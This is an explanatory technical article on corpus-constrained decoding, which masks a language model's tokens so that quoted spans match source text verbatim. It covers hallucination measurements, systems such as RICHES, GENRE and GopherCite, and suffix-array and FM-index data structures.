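# Corpus-constrained decoding: restricting a language model's output to text found in its sources

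## How models answer from documents, and where unsupported text comes in

Corpus-constrained decoding makes a language model write only text that appears word for word in a chosen set of documents. Before the model picks each token (a word or piece of a word), the method rules out every token that would produce a string not found in those documents by setting its probability to zero.

The corpus is the set of documents, which can be a whole library or just the few passages that a search returned for one question. The corpus mask is the operation that does the zeroing. The reason to use one is that language models given the right documents still write things the documents do not contain.

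### Picking the next token

A language model writes from left to right, one token at a time. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, might cut the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." into "The", "bridge", "opened", "in", "1932" and the full stop, though many tokenizers would split the year in two. After "The bridge opened in", the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which usually holds tens of thousands of tokens or more. These scores, called logits, can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens.

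pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ its probability. With a toy vocabulary of four tokens and made-up logits, the sum looks like this:

| Next token | Logit | *e* to the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1932 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.644 |
| 1931 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.237 |
| May | 1 | 2.72 | 0.087 |
| the | 0 | 1.00 | 0.032 |

The decoding method is the rule for then picking one token from the list. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it would choose "1931" in roughly one draw out of four. The temperature setting divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "1932" from 0.644 to 0.865, while temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest score, which is what people mean by temperature zero.

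Greedy decoding can miss the likeliest sentence because it commits to each token before it has seen what follows. One step earlier, after "The bridge opened", the model might give "in" a probability of 0.55 and "to" 0.45. Greedy decoding takes "in" and then "1932", for a combined probability of 0.55 × 0.644, or 0.354. But if "traffic" follows "to" with probability 0.9, then "The bridge opened to traffic" has a higher combined probability, 0.405, and greedy decoding misses it. At each step, beam search extends every partial text it has kept, then keeps the few highest-scoring results and permanently discards the rest. With a beam of two, it keeps both "in" and "to" after the first step, and "to traffic" scores highest after the second. In practice, programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, because a product of hundreds of small probabilities soon becomes too small for a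 computer to hold.

### Putting the documents in the prompt

The process described so far doesn't use a source document. The probabilities come from the model's training and the text in its prompt, and the training data may not mention the bridge in question or may give the wrong date for it.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fetches text before the model answers. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a retriever compares the question with the passages in a corpus, typically by turning both into vectors, and returns the closest few. The language model then writes an answer from the question and those passages. In newer "agentic" systems, the model runs several searches and rewrites its queries as it goes. In both versions, the fetched text is added to the prompt, and the model processes it like the rest of its input.

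That calculation has no step that rules out a token for being absent from the documents. Suppose the retriever finds a town leaflet with the sentence "The bridge opened in 1932." With the leaflet in the prompt, the logit for "1932" might go from 3 to 6. Its probability rises to 0.973 and that of "1931" falls to 0.018, so the wrong year still comes up about once in 56 draws. Softmax gives every token some chance because an exponential is never zero. Many systems drop the least likely tokens before drawing, but they do so by score alone, so a token that contradicts the leaflet stays in if its score is high enough.

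Greedy decoding would get the date right here, since "1932" is the most likely token. It doesn't help when the wrong token is the most likely, which happens for several reasons. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) note that models tend to override retrieved text with what they absorbed in training. If a thousand web pages give 1931, one sentence in a leaflet may not make "1932" the most likely token. The evidence may also be in the middle of a long prompt, where models often fail to use it, as Mishra and colleagues note. In other cases, the retriever returns the wrong passages. A pipeline that searches once and then writes cannot search again, so the model fills the gap with whatever is likely.

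Once a model starts writing unsupported text, it tends to continue. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) measured this on RAGTruth, a collection of texts that six older models, including GPT-4, wrote from supplied sources, with every unsupported stretch labeled. The chance that a token was unsupported was 0.006 after a supported token and 0.902 after an unsupported one. Itkin attributes this to the unsupported words becoming part of the model's input, which makes further unsupported words more likely. Some of the gap surely has a simpler cause, because a made-up fact usually takes several words to state (the median run was five tokens) and would show up as a run anyway. But if Itkin is even partly right, blocking the first unsupported token could also prevent some of those that would have followed, which is a good part of the appeal of intervening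 during decoding instead of checking the answer afterwards.

### False, unsupported, misquoted

People use the word "hallucination" for different faults. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) trace its meanings in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* Researchers working on text generation first used it for output unfaithful to a given source, and those working on chatbots later used it for output that is false about the world. Some researchers, including Kim and colleagues, now reserve it for errors that a model states with confidence. The oldest sense is the useful one for a method that compares output with documents, so from here on "hallucination" means output that the given sources do not support, whether or not it is true.

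Three faults need keeping apart, and the leaflet can illustrate all of them.

- **A false statement** is wrong about the world. "The bridge opened in 1931" is false if the bridge opened in 1932.
- **An unsupported statement** goes beyond the sources supplied. "The bridge opened in 1932 and cost two million pounds" is unsupported if the leaflet gives no cost, even if the town's accounts would bear the figure out.
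- **An invented quotation** attributes to a source words that are not in it. An answer might credit the leaflet with the phrase "a triumph of engineering" when the leaflet contains no such phrase.

An answer can have one of these faults without the others. If the printer had mistakenly put 1931 in the leaflet, an answer that copied the date would be false but fully supported and correctly quoted.

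A corpus mask directly prevents the invented quotation, because while the mask is on, the model cannot write a string of tokens that no document contains. It does not correct a misprint in the leaflet. It limits unsupported statements only indirectly. The two million pounds cannot appear unless those words are in the corpus, but the model can still combine words from the corpus into many unsupported statements.

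### How often models with sources still go beyond them

The largest recent measurement, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Roig filled a database with invented facts and used templates to generate documents from it, so the right answer to every question was known in advance and no model could have seen the material in training. Some questions deliberately asked about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. The only correct response to these was that the information is missing.

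With about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt, the best model, GLM 4.5, invented an answer to 1.19% of the trap questions. Most of the other leading models did so for about 5 to 7% of them, and the median model for about a quarter. These figures use each model's most favourable temperature. Most models invented answers more often when the prompts were longer, and none of the eleven that Roig tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%.

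In Roig's tests, Llama 3.1 70B found facts that were in a document about 90% of the time but invented an answer to 53% of the trap questions, so being good at finding facts in a source does not stop a model from adding to it. Setting the temperature to zero, the usual advice for factual work, did not reliably help. In 48 of 90 combinations of model, prompt length and hardware, a higher temperature gave fewer invented answers. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely token, which makes its answers more consistent but not necessarily correct.

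Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and the newest closed models do much better when the answer is not in the document. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, a 204-question test from an industry analyst site, asks models for a figure that a very long document does not contain. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, got every question right and GPT-5.5 got 98.1%, but Claude Opus 4.8 got only 81.4%. This is one small test, but it suggests that the crudest failure, making up an answer when there is none, is nearly gone in the strongest systems.

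Subtler failures have lasted longer. Vectara, which sells hallucination-detection software, has models summarise more than 7,700 articles and tells them to use only the given text. Its detector flagged hallucinations in 13.6% of the summaries by Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, and in 3.3% of those by the best performer, the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, let models search the web and cite what they found, then checked whether each cited source exists as described and whether its content backs the claim. On research questions, Claude Opus 4.5 got the reference wrong in 7.0% of claims and GPT-5.2-thinking in 6.4%. The content failed to back the claim far more often, in 29.5% of cases for Claude and 51.6% for GPT. One of the failed claims was that SimpleQA, a set of test questions for language models, covers "time-sensitive knowledge".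 The SimpleQA paper is real and was cited correctly, but the set's creators required answers that do not change over time. Some of these failures come from retrieval more than from writing, since the models could not open PDF files from the links they found and many research papers are available only as PDFs. Even so, search eliminated most of the bad references but left many claims that misreported their sources.

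The newest systems have a milder version of the same problem. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) took the main conclusions from long cited reports by seven systems and used a language model to check each one against the full contents of the documents its report cited. For every system, on every set of questions, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol had one of the lowest rates, at 25 to 27%, while Claude Opus 5.5 overstated about half of its conclusions and Gemini Deep Research 85% or more. In all the closed systems, fewer than 2% of conclusions had no real basis in the sources. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because they come from an automated judge, but the differences between systems are far too large to be noise.

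### Verbatim match and support

These numbers can't be combined into a single hallucination rate because the tests count different things. They do show that the best systems now invent claims from nothing less often than they misreport or overstate a real source. How much a corpus mask can help with that depends on the difference between two properties that are easily confused.

A stretch of output is a verbatim match if it occurs word for word in the corpus. A computer can check this exactly without understanding the text. Output is supported only if the sources, read in context, establish what it says. If the leaflet also contained the sentence "Visitors often believe that the bridge opened in 1931," the words "the bridge opened in 1931" would be a verbatim match, even though the leaflet establishes the opposite. Conversely, the leaflet fully supports "The opening took place in 1932" but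 doesn't contain that wording, so a mask would block it.

Singha Roy and colleagues describe a report that concluded that generating images token by token, as language models generate text, looks more promising than the approach of Stable Diffusion, a well-known family of image generators. In one of the report's sources, the paper on the token-based model Emu3, Emu3 beat the Stable Diffusion model SDXL when human judges compared their images. But a table in the same paper shows a lower score for Emu3 than for SDXL on GenEval, another test of image generation. A system could copy the sentence about the human judges exactly, and a reader who saw only that sentence would still draw a stronger conclusion than the paper supports.

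## The corpus mask, step by step

The corpus mask checks only the constrained span, which is the text the model has written since the mask came on. Anything the model writes while the mask is off is free text.

### Permitted tokens

Call the span so far s and the vocabulary V. The permitted tokens are those that follow s somewhere in the corpus:

P(s) = { v ∈ V : s followed by v occurs in some document }

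A sequence of tokens occurs in the corpus only if the tokens appear next to each other, in order, within a single document. *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Signé, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for a system that quotes from retrieved passages. The mask must also allow the end marker, a special token that closes the span and switches the mask off.

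All other tokens lose their logits before the softmax:

z′ᵥ = zᵥ if v ∈ P(s) or v is the end marker; z′ᵥ = −∞ otherwise

Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, the blocked tokens drop out of the sum, and the remaining ones divide the whole probability among themselves:

p′ᵥ = pᵥ / Σᵤ pᵤ, where u runs over the tokens that the mask lets through

Suppose the corpus contains both "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in May". After "The bridge opened in", the toy model gave "1932" a probability of 0.644 and "May" 0.087. The mask removes "1931" and "the". Dividing the two remaining probabilities by their sum raises them to 0.881 and 0.119 (leaving the end marker aside). This doesn't change their ratio, so "1932" is still about 7.4 times as likely as "May".

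Prompting, fine-tuning and reweighting only make a bad token less likely, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Constrained LLM Generation over a Refinement Order of Grammar Fragments*, which applies masks to program code. A mask rules the token out at any temperature, because it sets the token's score to minus infinity and dividing by the temperature doesn't change that.

### Why every span is a verbatim match

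We can show by induction on the span's length that the span is a verbatim match after every step, including the last. Before the first token the span is empty, and an empty string occurs in any document. Suppose the span s occurs in a document. The model can only pick the end marker or a token in P(s), because every other token has probability zero. If it picks the end marker, the finished span is s, which occurs by assumption. If it picks a permitted token v, the new span is s followed by v, which occurs in some document by the definition of P(s).

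The argument is this short because every prefix of a verbatim match is itself a verbatim match. Most constraints lack this property. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a framework for constraining program code, has to check at each step whether the unfinished text can still become acceptable. In one of its examples, the output must be a sum of odd numbers with an even total, and "1+2" has to stay legal because it could continue as "1+221". A corpus mask doesn't need to look ahead, because a span that matches so far is already acceptable.

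The proof is about tokens, though, and tokens aren't always whole words. If a tokenizer splits "1932" into "19" and "32", the model can close the span after "The bridge opened in 19". That string is in the leaflet, so the proof holds, but no reader would call it a quotation. Allowing the end marker only at the end of a word fixes this. A mask that compares tokens accepts only verbatim text, but it can reject some of it, because most tokenizers can split the same text in more than one way. If the stored corpus has "Warsaw" as a single token and the model starts to write it as "War" and "saw", the mask blocks "War" even though the finished text would have been identical.

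The first token of a span is almost unrestricted. When s is empty, P(s) contains every token in the corpus, which in a sizable library includes nearly all everyday vocabulary. The mask tightens as the span grows, because longer strings occur in fewer places. Once the string occurs in only one place, the model can only copy the next token or close the span.

Programs often store a corpus as one long string, so a span that runs from the end of one document into the start of the next could count as a match. Putting a separator between documents prevents this, provided the mask never permits the separator.

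The permitted set can be empty only when s occurs at the very end of a document, because anywhere else some token follows s and is permitted. If the set is empty and the mask also bars the end marker, every logit is minus infinity and the softmax divides zero by zero. Signé and colleagues keep the end marker available, so it gets a probability of 1 and the span closes. They also bar the token that ends the whole answer until the span has closed, so that no answer stops inside an open quotation.

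### The Curies, token by token

This example uses a corpus with a single document, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. Pierre Curie was born in Paris." Each word and each full stop is one token. Someone asks where Marie Curie was born, and the model opens a constrained span. The probabilities below are invented, and tokens not listed have negligible probability.

| Span so far | Model's probabilities | Permitted tokens | After masking |
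|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | Marie 0.60, She 0.25, Curie 0.10, Maria 0.05 | all nine different tokens in the document | Marie 0.857, Curie 0.143 |
| Marie | Curie 0.80, Skłodowska 0.20 | Curie | Curie 1 |
| Marie Curie | was 0.90, grew 0.10 | was | was 1 |
| Marie Curie was | born 0.70, a 0.30 | born | born 1 |
| Marie Curie was born | in 0.95, on 0.05 | in | in 1 |
| Marie Curie was born in | Paris 0.50, Warsaw 0.30, Poland 0.20 | Warsaw | Warsaw 1 |
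| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | full stop 0.80, comma 0.15, end marker 0.05 | full stop | full stop 0.941, end marker 0.059 |
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. | end marker 0.90, She 0.09, Pierre 0.01 | Pierre | end marker 0.989, Pierre 0.011 |

In the sixth row, the most likely token is "Paris", which is wrong. "Paris" is in the corpus, but never after "Marie Curie was born in", so the mask blocks it and leaves only "Warsaw". The mask also blocks "Poland", although it would have been true. In the last row, "Pierre" is permitted because both sentences are in the same document. If each sentence were a separate document, the permitted set would be empty there and the span would have to close.

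One draw in seven starts with "Curie" instead of "Marie". "Curie" occurs twice, followed both times by "was born in", so the mask then permits both "Warsaw" and "Paris". If the model's probabilities at that step are the same as before, "Paris" gets 0.50 / 0.80, or 0.625. About 9% of all draws therefore produce "Curie was born in Paris", which is copied verbatim from the sentence about Pierre but is the wrong answer to a question about Marie.

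### Words, windows, spans and sentences

The mask described so far checks the whole span. A looser mask checks only the most recent words, and permits a token if the last n − 1 words followed by that token occur somewhere in the corpus. If n = 1, it permits any word that appears in the corpus, and if n has no limit, it is the same as the whole-span check.

With the Curie corpus, "Marie Curie was born in Paris" passes a check that uses windows of up to five words. The sentence contains two five-word windows. "Marie Curie was born in" occurs in the first sentence of the corpus, and "Curie was born in Paris" occurs in the second. Every shorter window lies inside one of these two, so it occurs as well. The full six-word string occurs nowhere in the corpus, so rejecting it requires checking all six words at once.

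The two sentences share a run of four words, "Curie was born in", and the false sentence switches from one source to the other inside that run. To catch the switch, a window has to include the whole run and the word on each side, so a run of k words needs a window of at least k + 2. In contracts or drug leaflets, where long sentences recur with one figure changed, k can be very large, and short windows can't reliably catch the switch.

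A complete-sentence check is even stricter, because the span must begin at the start of a stored sentence and the end marker is allowed only at the end of that sentence. For the Curie corpus, the first permitted set shrinks to "Marie" and "Pierre", which also rules out the draws that began with "Curie".

| What the mask checks | "Marie Curie was born in Paris" | "Curie was born in Paris" |
|---|---|---|
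| Single words | passes | passes |
| Windows of two to five words | passes | passes |
| Whole span | blocked at "Paris" | passes |
| Complete stored sentence | blocked at "Paris" | blocked at "Curie" |

*STOC-TOT* (Bi, Hajialigol and colleagues, 2024) uses the single-word check. It handles questions that need facts from several passages. It prompts a model to split the question into smaller ones, answers those, and follows the line of reasoning that the model rates as most likely to succeed. When the model writes an answer, it may use only words from a "vocabulary bank", which holds the words of the question and the evidence, minus common English words such as "the". For the open Llama models, the code sets the score of every other word to minus infinity. The researchers could not access the scores inside OpenAI's GPT models, so they put the bank in the prompt and told the model to use only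 those words.

The results give little support to Bi and colleagues' view that the constraint makes answers more grounded in the evidence. On 200 questions from HotpotQA, a standard test set, the vocabulary bank raised the share of exactly right answers from 40.5% to 45.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 59.5% to 62% for GPT-4, but these models had no mask, only an instruction. The three Llama models, which did have a mask, gained 0, 1 and 2.5 percentage points, or at most five questions. The instruction also doesn't seem to have been binding, since one of GPT-4's wrong answers was "siri remote and devices with netsupport manager software", and a bank without common words should not contain "and" or "with". The prompt also told the model to answer directly and without explanations, which may account for some of the improvement on a test that demands the exact wording.

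Even a properly enforced word bank only weakly limits what the model can claim, because most false statements about the Curies use the same words as the true ones. Its advantage is that the model can put facts from several passages into one sentence, which a whole-span mask prevents.

The designer of a stricter mask has to decide what counts as a unit. Jain, Baldini Soares and Kwiatkowski (2024), in *From RAG to RICHES*, compared several options for RICHES, a Google DeepMind system that finds evidence by writing it out under a mask. The model could write the title of a Wikipedia page and section, and the system would then use an ordinary word-matching score to pick a paragraph from that section. The model could also write a paragraph, a sentence or a proposition, which is a short sentence rewritten from a document to state one fact and be understood alone.

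Paragraphs in the corpus average 58.5 words, and few of those words may be relevant to the question. Sentences average 21 words but often depend on their neighbours. For example, "He has 7M followers on Twitter" doesn't tell the reader who "he" is. The corresponding proposition, "Tom Cruise has 7M followers on Twitter", does, and propositions average just 11 words. With propositions, the first attempt found the right evidence for 33.9% of test questions, compared with 20.6% with sentences and 19.0% with paragraphs.

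The drawback is that a language model wrote the propositions. A span that matches one word for word may not match any original document, so the guarantee covers text that could contain errors. When asked who the girl is in the video for Green Day's "21 Guns", RICHES produced the stored proposition "The girl in the music video is Teresa Lourenco." The source passage was about the video for Lenny Kravitz's "Again", but the rewriting had left out the song's title. A complete-sentence check can't catch this error because the sentence is in the corpus exactly as written.

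### The whole collection or the retrieved passages

When the corpus is only the retrieved passages, the permitted set is smaller than with a whole library. The passages are also in the model's prompt, so the model can attend to the text before copying it.

A mask over the retrieved passages improves the output when the retriever finds the right passage, but can make it worse when the retriever doesn't. Suppose each Curie sentence is a separate passage and the retriever returns only the one about Marie. "Curie was born in" now has a single continuation, "Warsaw", and the 9% of wrong draws disappear. But a retriever that relied too much on the surname might return only the passage about Pierre. The mask would then block both "Marie" and "Warsaw". Unless the model could decline to answer, the closest it could get in a constrained span would be "Curie was born in Paris".

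When the mask covers the whole collection, as in RICHES, there is no separate retriever that could fail. The prompt contains the question, instructions and a few examples, but no documents. The model therefore has to generate the evidence from what it learned in training, and the mask restricts it to sentences in the collection. In one illustration, the model has written "Joker is played by" and might continue with "Nolan". No text in the collection continues that way, so the mask removes "Nolan" and leaves the continuations that do occur.

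A verbatim match is also less informative in a larger corpus, because a wrong or irrelevant string is more likely to occur somewhere in it, perhaps in a novel, an outdated page or a passage about somebody else with the same name. This affects short spans most. Jain and colleagues note that a short string can point to many paragraphs, while a long one effectively identifies a single paragraph. The phrase "born in Paris" leads to one person in a two-sentence corpus but to thousands in Wikipedia, where the match alone gives no reason to think that any of them is the person in the question.

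### Turning the mask on and off within an answer

Few useful answers consist entirely of copied text. A model also has to connect its quotations, compare them and draw conclusions from them, and the mask must be off while it does this. The earliest corpus-constrained systems avoided the problem by producing very short outputs.

*Autoregressive Entity Retrieval* (De Cao, Izacard and colleagues, 2020) introduced GENRE, whose corpus is a list of about six million Wikipedia page titles. Given a sentence that mentions a person or thing, GENRE writes the title of the page it refers to, and the mask ensures that the output is a complete title from the list. The purpose was to find the right page, and hallucination mattered only because an invented title has no page. GENRE was scored by F1, which penalizes both wrong and missing answers. Averaged over six test sets, it scored 79.6 out of 100 without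 a mask, 85.1 when the mask allowed all the titles, and 88.8 when it allowed only a shortlist of candidates for each mention. Narrowing the corpus this way should help when the right title is usually on the shortlist.

A second version of GENRE switches between masks as it writes. It copies a text and adds links, turning "Leonardo" in a sentence about the Mona Lisa into "[Leonardo](Leonardo da Vinci)". Outside the brackets, the model can only copy the next token of the input or open a square bracket. Inside the square brackets, it can copy the next token or close the brackets. Inside the round brackets, it can only write a page title.

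*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) presented GopherCite, which added the free text. The model first makes a claim in its own words, then gives the title of a document and a supporting quotation from it. Special punctuation separates the three parts, and a small program uses it to decide what to mask. The model can use any token in the claim, but the title must match a document in the prompt, and the quotation must come from the documents there, which together took up at most about 4,000 tokens. After a short round of fine-tuning, the largest model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time without a mask.

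GopherCite's rule for quotations has a gap, at least as the paper states it. Inside a quotation, the mask permits tokens that continue it and tokens that begin a new one, and any token in the documents can begin a new one. Taken literally, the rule allows "Paris" to follow "Marie Curie was born in", so the check is no stronger than a vocabulary bank. Some example answers in the prompts mark such joins with "[...]", which warns the reader. Menick and colleagues also describe their implementation as an unfinished prototype. During training they still had to penalise quotations that didn't match their source, and a finished mask would have prevented such quotations.

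RICHES combines free text with a mask over a very large corpus. It uses ordinary instruction-following models, mainly Google's PaLM 2, with no additional training. Following three worked examples in the prompt, the model writes a few keywords as free text, opens a span with «, writes a piece of evidence under the mask, and closes the span with ». It can repeat these steps several times before writing its answer, also as free text.

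Asked who in the Bible had a baby at 100, the model first wrote the keywords "Sarah's age at birth of Isaac" and then the span « Sarah was 90 years old when Isaac was born. » A second set of keywords led to « Abraham was 100 years old when Isaac was born. » The model then answered "Sarah and Abraham". Both spans come from the corpus, but only Abraham was 100. The error is in the free text, which was not checked against the corpus.

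Jain and colleagues write the whole scheme as one formula:

P(y | x, K) = (1/Z) × ∏ 1ₖ(q) × ∏ P(yᵢ | y₀, …, yᵢ₋₁, x)

Here x is the prompt, y the complete output and K the set of strings that a span may contain. The last product is the usual probability of the output, with one factor per token. The other product has one factor for each span q between the markers, and the indicator function 1ₖ(q) equals 1 if the span is in K and 0 if it isn't. A single span that isn't in K therefore gives the whole output a probability of zero, however probable it was under the model alone. Free text has no factor in that product, so it is unrestricted. Z is the total probability of all outputs whose spans are all in K, and dividing by it makes their probabilities add up to 1.

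RICHES blocks tokens one at a time as the model writes, rather than computing Z by listing every possible output, which no program could do. Blocking tokens this way excludes the same invented spans as the formula, but doesn't necessarily give the remaining outputs the formula's probabilities.

The mask's strictness depends on what K contains. RICHES prompts the model to write complete sentences, but its index accepts any string of consecutive tokens from the corpus, so the model sometimes wrote fragments instead. For a question about the minimum age for buying a BB gun, it wrote only "18 years of age or older.", which Jain and colleagues class as a partial phrase. A reader can't tell from those words what the age limit applies to.

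RICHES uses beam search, which ranks several partial texts at each step. Ranking, unlike sampling, doesn't need probabilities that add up to 1, so the RICHES code sets the probabilities of blocked tokens to zero and leaves the others unchanged. GENRE does the same, and De Cao and colleagues found this more effective than rescaling the remaining probabilities. In the Curie example, "Warsaw" would keep its original 0.30 instead of rising to 1, and the whole span, including the end marker, would score 0.062 instead of 0.798. A span that the model was unlikely to write without the mask therefore ranks below one that it would have written anyway.

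The same thought can be phrased in many slightly different ways in free text, so ten versions of one keyword phrase could fill all ten places in the beam and leave no room for different pieces of evidence. RICHES therefore considers only the most likely next token for each partial text while the mask is off, and up to ten possible next tokens while it is on. The corpus contains 256 million propositions, about 2.8 billion words. Inside a span, the program needs a new list of permitted tokens for every partial text in the beam each time the model writes a token.

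## Finding the permitted tokens in a large corpus

The simplest way to find the permitted tokens is to search the whole corpus for the span so far and note which token follows each occurrence. The search time is proportional to the size of the corpus. SEAL, a search system that Bevilacqua, Ottaviano and colleagues introduced in *Autoregressive Search Engines* (2022), uses 13.4 GB of Wikipedia text. If a computer reads 10 GB per second from memory, searching that text takes about 1.3 seconds per token, or about 27 seconds for a 20-token span. A small language model on a fast chip generates a token in about a hundredth of a second.

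An index sorts the positions in the corpus once, in advance, so that each step needs only a few look-ups. Without an index, the program could remember where the span so far occurs and check only those places at the next step, but after a common first token such as "the", it would have tens of millions of places to check in Wikipedia.

### Prefix trees and suffix trees

A prefix tree, or trie, stores a list of strings and merges their shared beginnings. Each node represents a prefix, and each branch out of the node is a token that can come next. If the list contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." and "Marie Curie won two Nobel Prizes.", the two sentences share nodes up to "Marie Curie", where the tree divides into "was" and "won". The program tracks its current node, and the branches out of that node are the permitted tokens. The time per step depends on the number of branches, not on the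 length of the list. Memory grows with the total length of the strings, counting shared beginnings once.

GENRE uses a prefix tree for its six million page titles. A prefix tree is also enough when every span must be a complete sentence, because each span then begins at the start of a stored string. If a span can start anywhere, the tree has to store every suffix of every document (the text from each token to the end). A passage of 100 tokens has 100 suffixes totaling 5,050 tokens, and SEAL's corpus contains about 21 million such passages. Bevilacqua and colleagues reject prefix trees for this reason.

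A suffix tree holds the same suffixes in much less space. Long strings usually occur only once, so most nodes in the prefix tree have a single branch. The suffix tree replaces each unbranched run with one edge, which records where the run starts and ends in the text instead of repeating its tokens. A text of n tokens then needs at most about 2n nodes, so memory grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. The program finds permitted tokens as before, except that when it is partway along an edge, only the next token on that edge is permitted.

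Each node still takes up far more storage than the token it came from. Xu, Liu and colleagues report in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) that an earlier search system, which used a close relative of the suffix tree called a suffix automaton, needed 29 times as much storage as its text. At the same ratio, SEAL's corpus would need almost 390 GB. Suffix trees therefore suit small corpora best. Signé and colleagues build a new one for every question, using only the passages supplied with that question.

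### Suffix arrays

A suffix array replaces the tree with a sorted list. Take the five-token text "Marie Curie met Pierre Curie" and sort its suffixes alphabetically:

| Row | Starts at token | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Curie |
| 2 | 2 | Curie met Pierre Curie |
| 3 | 1 | Marie Curie met Pierre Curie |
| 4 | 3 | met Pierre Curie |
| 5 | 4 | Pierre Curie |

The array stores only the middle column (5, 2, 1, 3, 4), and the program reads the words from the text. Suffixes that begin with a given span are next to each other, so the program can find the first and last by binary search. Each step halves the list, so searching 2.8 billion entries takes about 32 steps. For "Curie", the program finds rows 1 and 2. The text ends after "Curie" in row 1, and "met" follows it in row 2, so "met" is the only permitted token. Suffixes within a range are also sorted by their next token, so when the range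 is long, the program uses further binary searches to jump from each permitted token to the next.

A suffix array's memory use also grows in proportion to the text, but with a smaller constant. According to Xu and colleagues, the array and its text together take up six times the size of the corpus. At that ratio, SEAL's Wikipedia text would need about 80 GB, which fits in the memory of a large server but is expensive.

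### The FM-index

Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini introduced the FM-index in 2000. It is a compressed suffix array that can reconstruct the text, so the program no longer has to store a separate copy.

An FM-index can extend a search only at the front, by adding the token that comes before the string it has already matched, but a language model adds tokens at the end. Indexing the text in reverse solves this, because the tokens that come before a string in the reversed text are the ones that come after it in the original.

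Reversed, and with $ to mark the end, the example becomes "Curie Pierre met Curie Marie $". The program lists every rotation of this string, which means moving tokens one at a time from the front to the back, and sorts the rotations with $ first:

| Row | First column | Middle | Last column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $ | Curie Pierre met Curie | Marie |
| 2 | Curie | Marie $ Curie Pierre | met |
| 3 | Curie | Pierre met Curie Marie | $ |
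| 4 | Marie | $ Curie Pierre met | Curie |
| 5 | met | Curie Marie $ Curie | Pierre |
| 6 | Pierre | met Curie Marie $ | Curie |

The last column is the Burrows-Wheeler transform of the text. Because the rows are rotations, the last token of a row comes just before its first token in the stored text, and so just after it in the original. Rows 2 and 3 both begin with "Curie"; row 2 ends in "met" and row 3 in $. So the model can write "met" after "Curie", and the $ means the other occurrence of "Curie" is at the end of the text.

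To search, the program needs only the last column and one count per token. C(v) is the number of tokens in the stored text that sort before v. Here C(Curie) is 1, C(Marie) is 3, C(met) is 4 and C(Pierre) is 5. If the span so far corresponds to rows a to b and the model adds the token v, the new range runs from a′ to b′:

a′ = C(v) + Occ(v, a − 1) + 1

b′ = C(v) + Occ(v, b)

Occ(v, i) is the number of times v appears in the first i entries of the last column. Suppose the model writes "Curie met Pierre Curie":

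| Span so far | a′ | b′ | Rows | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | | | 1 to 6 | any token in the text |
| Curie | 1 + 0 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 2 to 3 | met, or end of text |
| Curie met | 4 + 0 + 1 | 4 + 1 | 5 | Pierre |
| Curie met Pierre | 5 + 0 + 1 | 5 + 1 | 6 | Curie |
| Curie met Pierre Curie | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 3 | end of text |

Testing whether "Pierre" can come straight after "Curie" gives a range from row 6 to row 5, which is empty because "Curie Pierre" doesn't occur in the original text.

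The last step uses the counts to find the right "Curie". The name appears twice in each column, and the two occurrences are in the same order in both columns because that order depends on the tokens that follow the name in the stored text. The "Curie" at the end of row 6 is the second in the last column, so it is also the second in the first column, which is in row 3. The text ends there, so the span has to close. After "Marie Curie", the same calculation leads to row 2, where "met" can follow.

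An index of unreversed text would find the same occurrences, but its last column would show the tokens before them. To find the tokens that follow, the program would have to trace each occurrence back to its place in the text, which could mean millions of look-ups for a common phrase. Bevilacqua and colleagues describe the backward search without mentioning the reversal, and their worked example, the string CABAC, reads the same in both directions, so it can't show whether the text was reversed. But in their diagram of SEAL, the last column beside "carbon" lists "tax", "dioxide" and "atom", the tokens that can follow "carbon", as it would in an index of reversed text.

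Listing the possible next tokens takes at most O(|V| log |V|) operations, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary. This means that the number of operations grows no faster than |V| log |V|, whatever the size of the corpus. The bound comes from the wavelet tree, the structure that stores the last column. The tree repeatedly splits the vocabulary in half, and at each split it records one bit per entry to show which half the entry belongs to. With 50,000 tokens, it has about 16 levels, so counting one token takes about 16 steps. To list the different tokens in a range, the program descends only into halves that contain at least one entry from the range. It therefore approaches the upper limit of about 800,000 steps only when nearly the whole vocabulary is permitted, as at the start of a span. Once a span has only one possible continuation, finding it takes about 16 steps.

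The transform also makes the text easier to compress, because it brings repeated tokens together. SEAL's index takes up 8.8 GB, about two-thirds of the size of the plain text, and SEAL doesn't need to store the text separately. A vector index for DPR, a standard neural retriever, takes up 64.6 GB for the same passages. Xu and colleagues reduced their FM-indexes to 44% of the size of the text. Part of that space stores every 32nd entry of the suffix array, which the program uses to locate matches in the text. A system needs these entries to cite its sources, but not to compute the mask.

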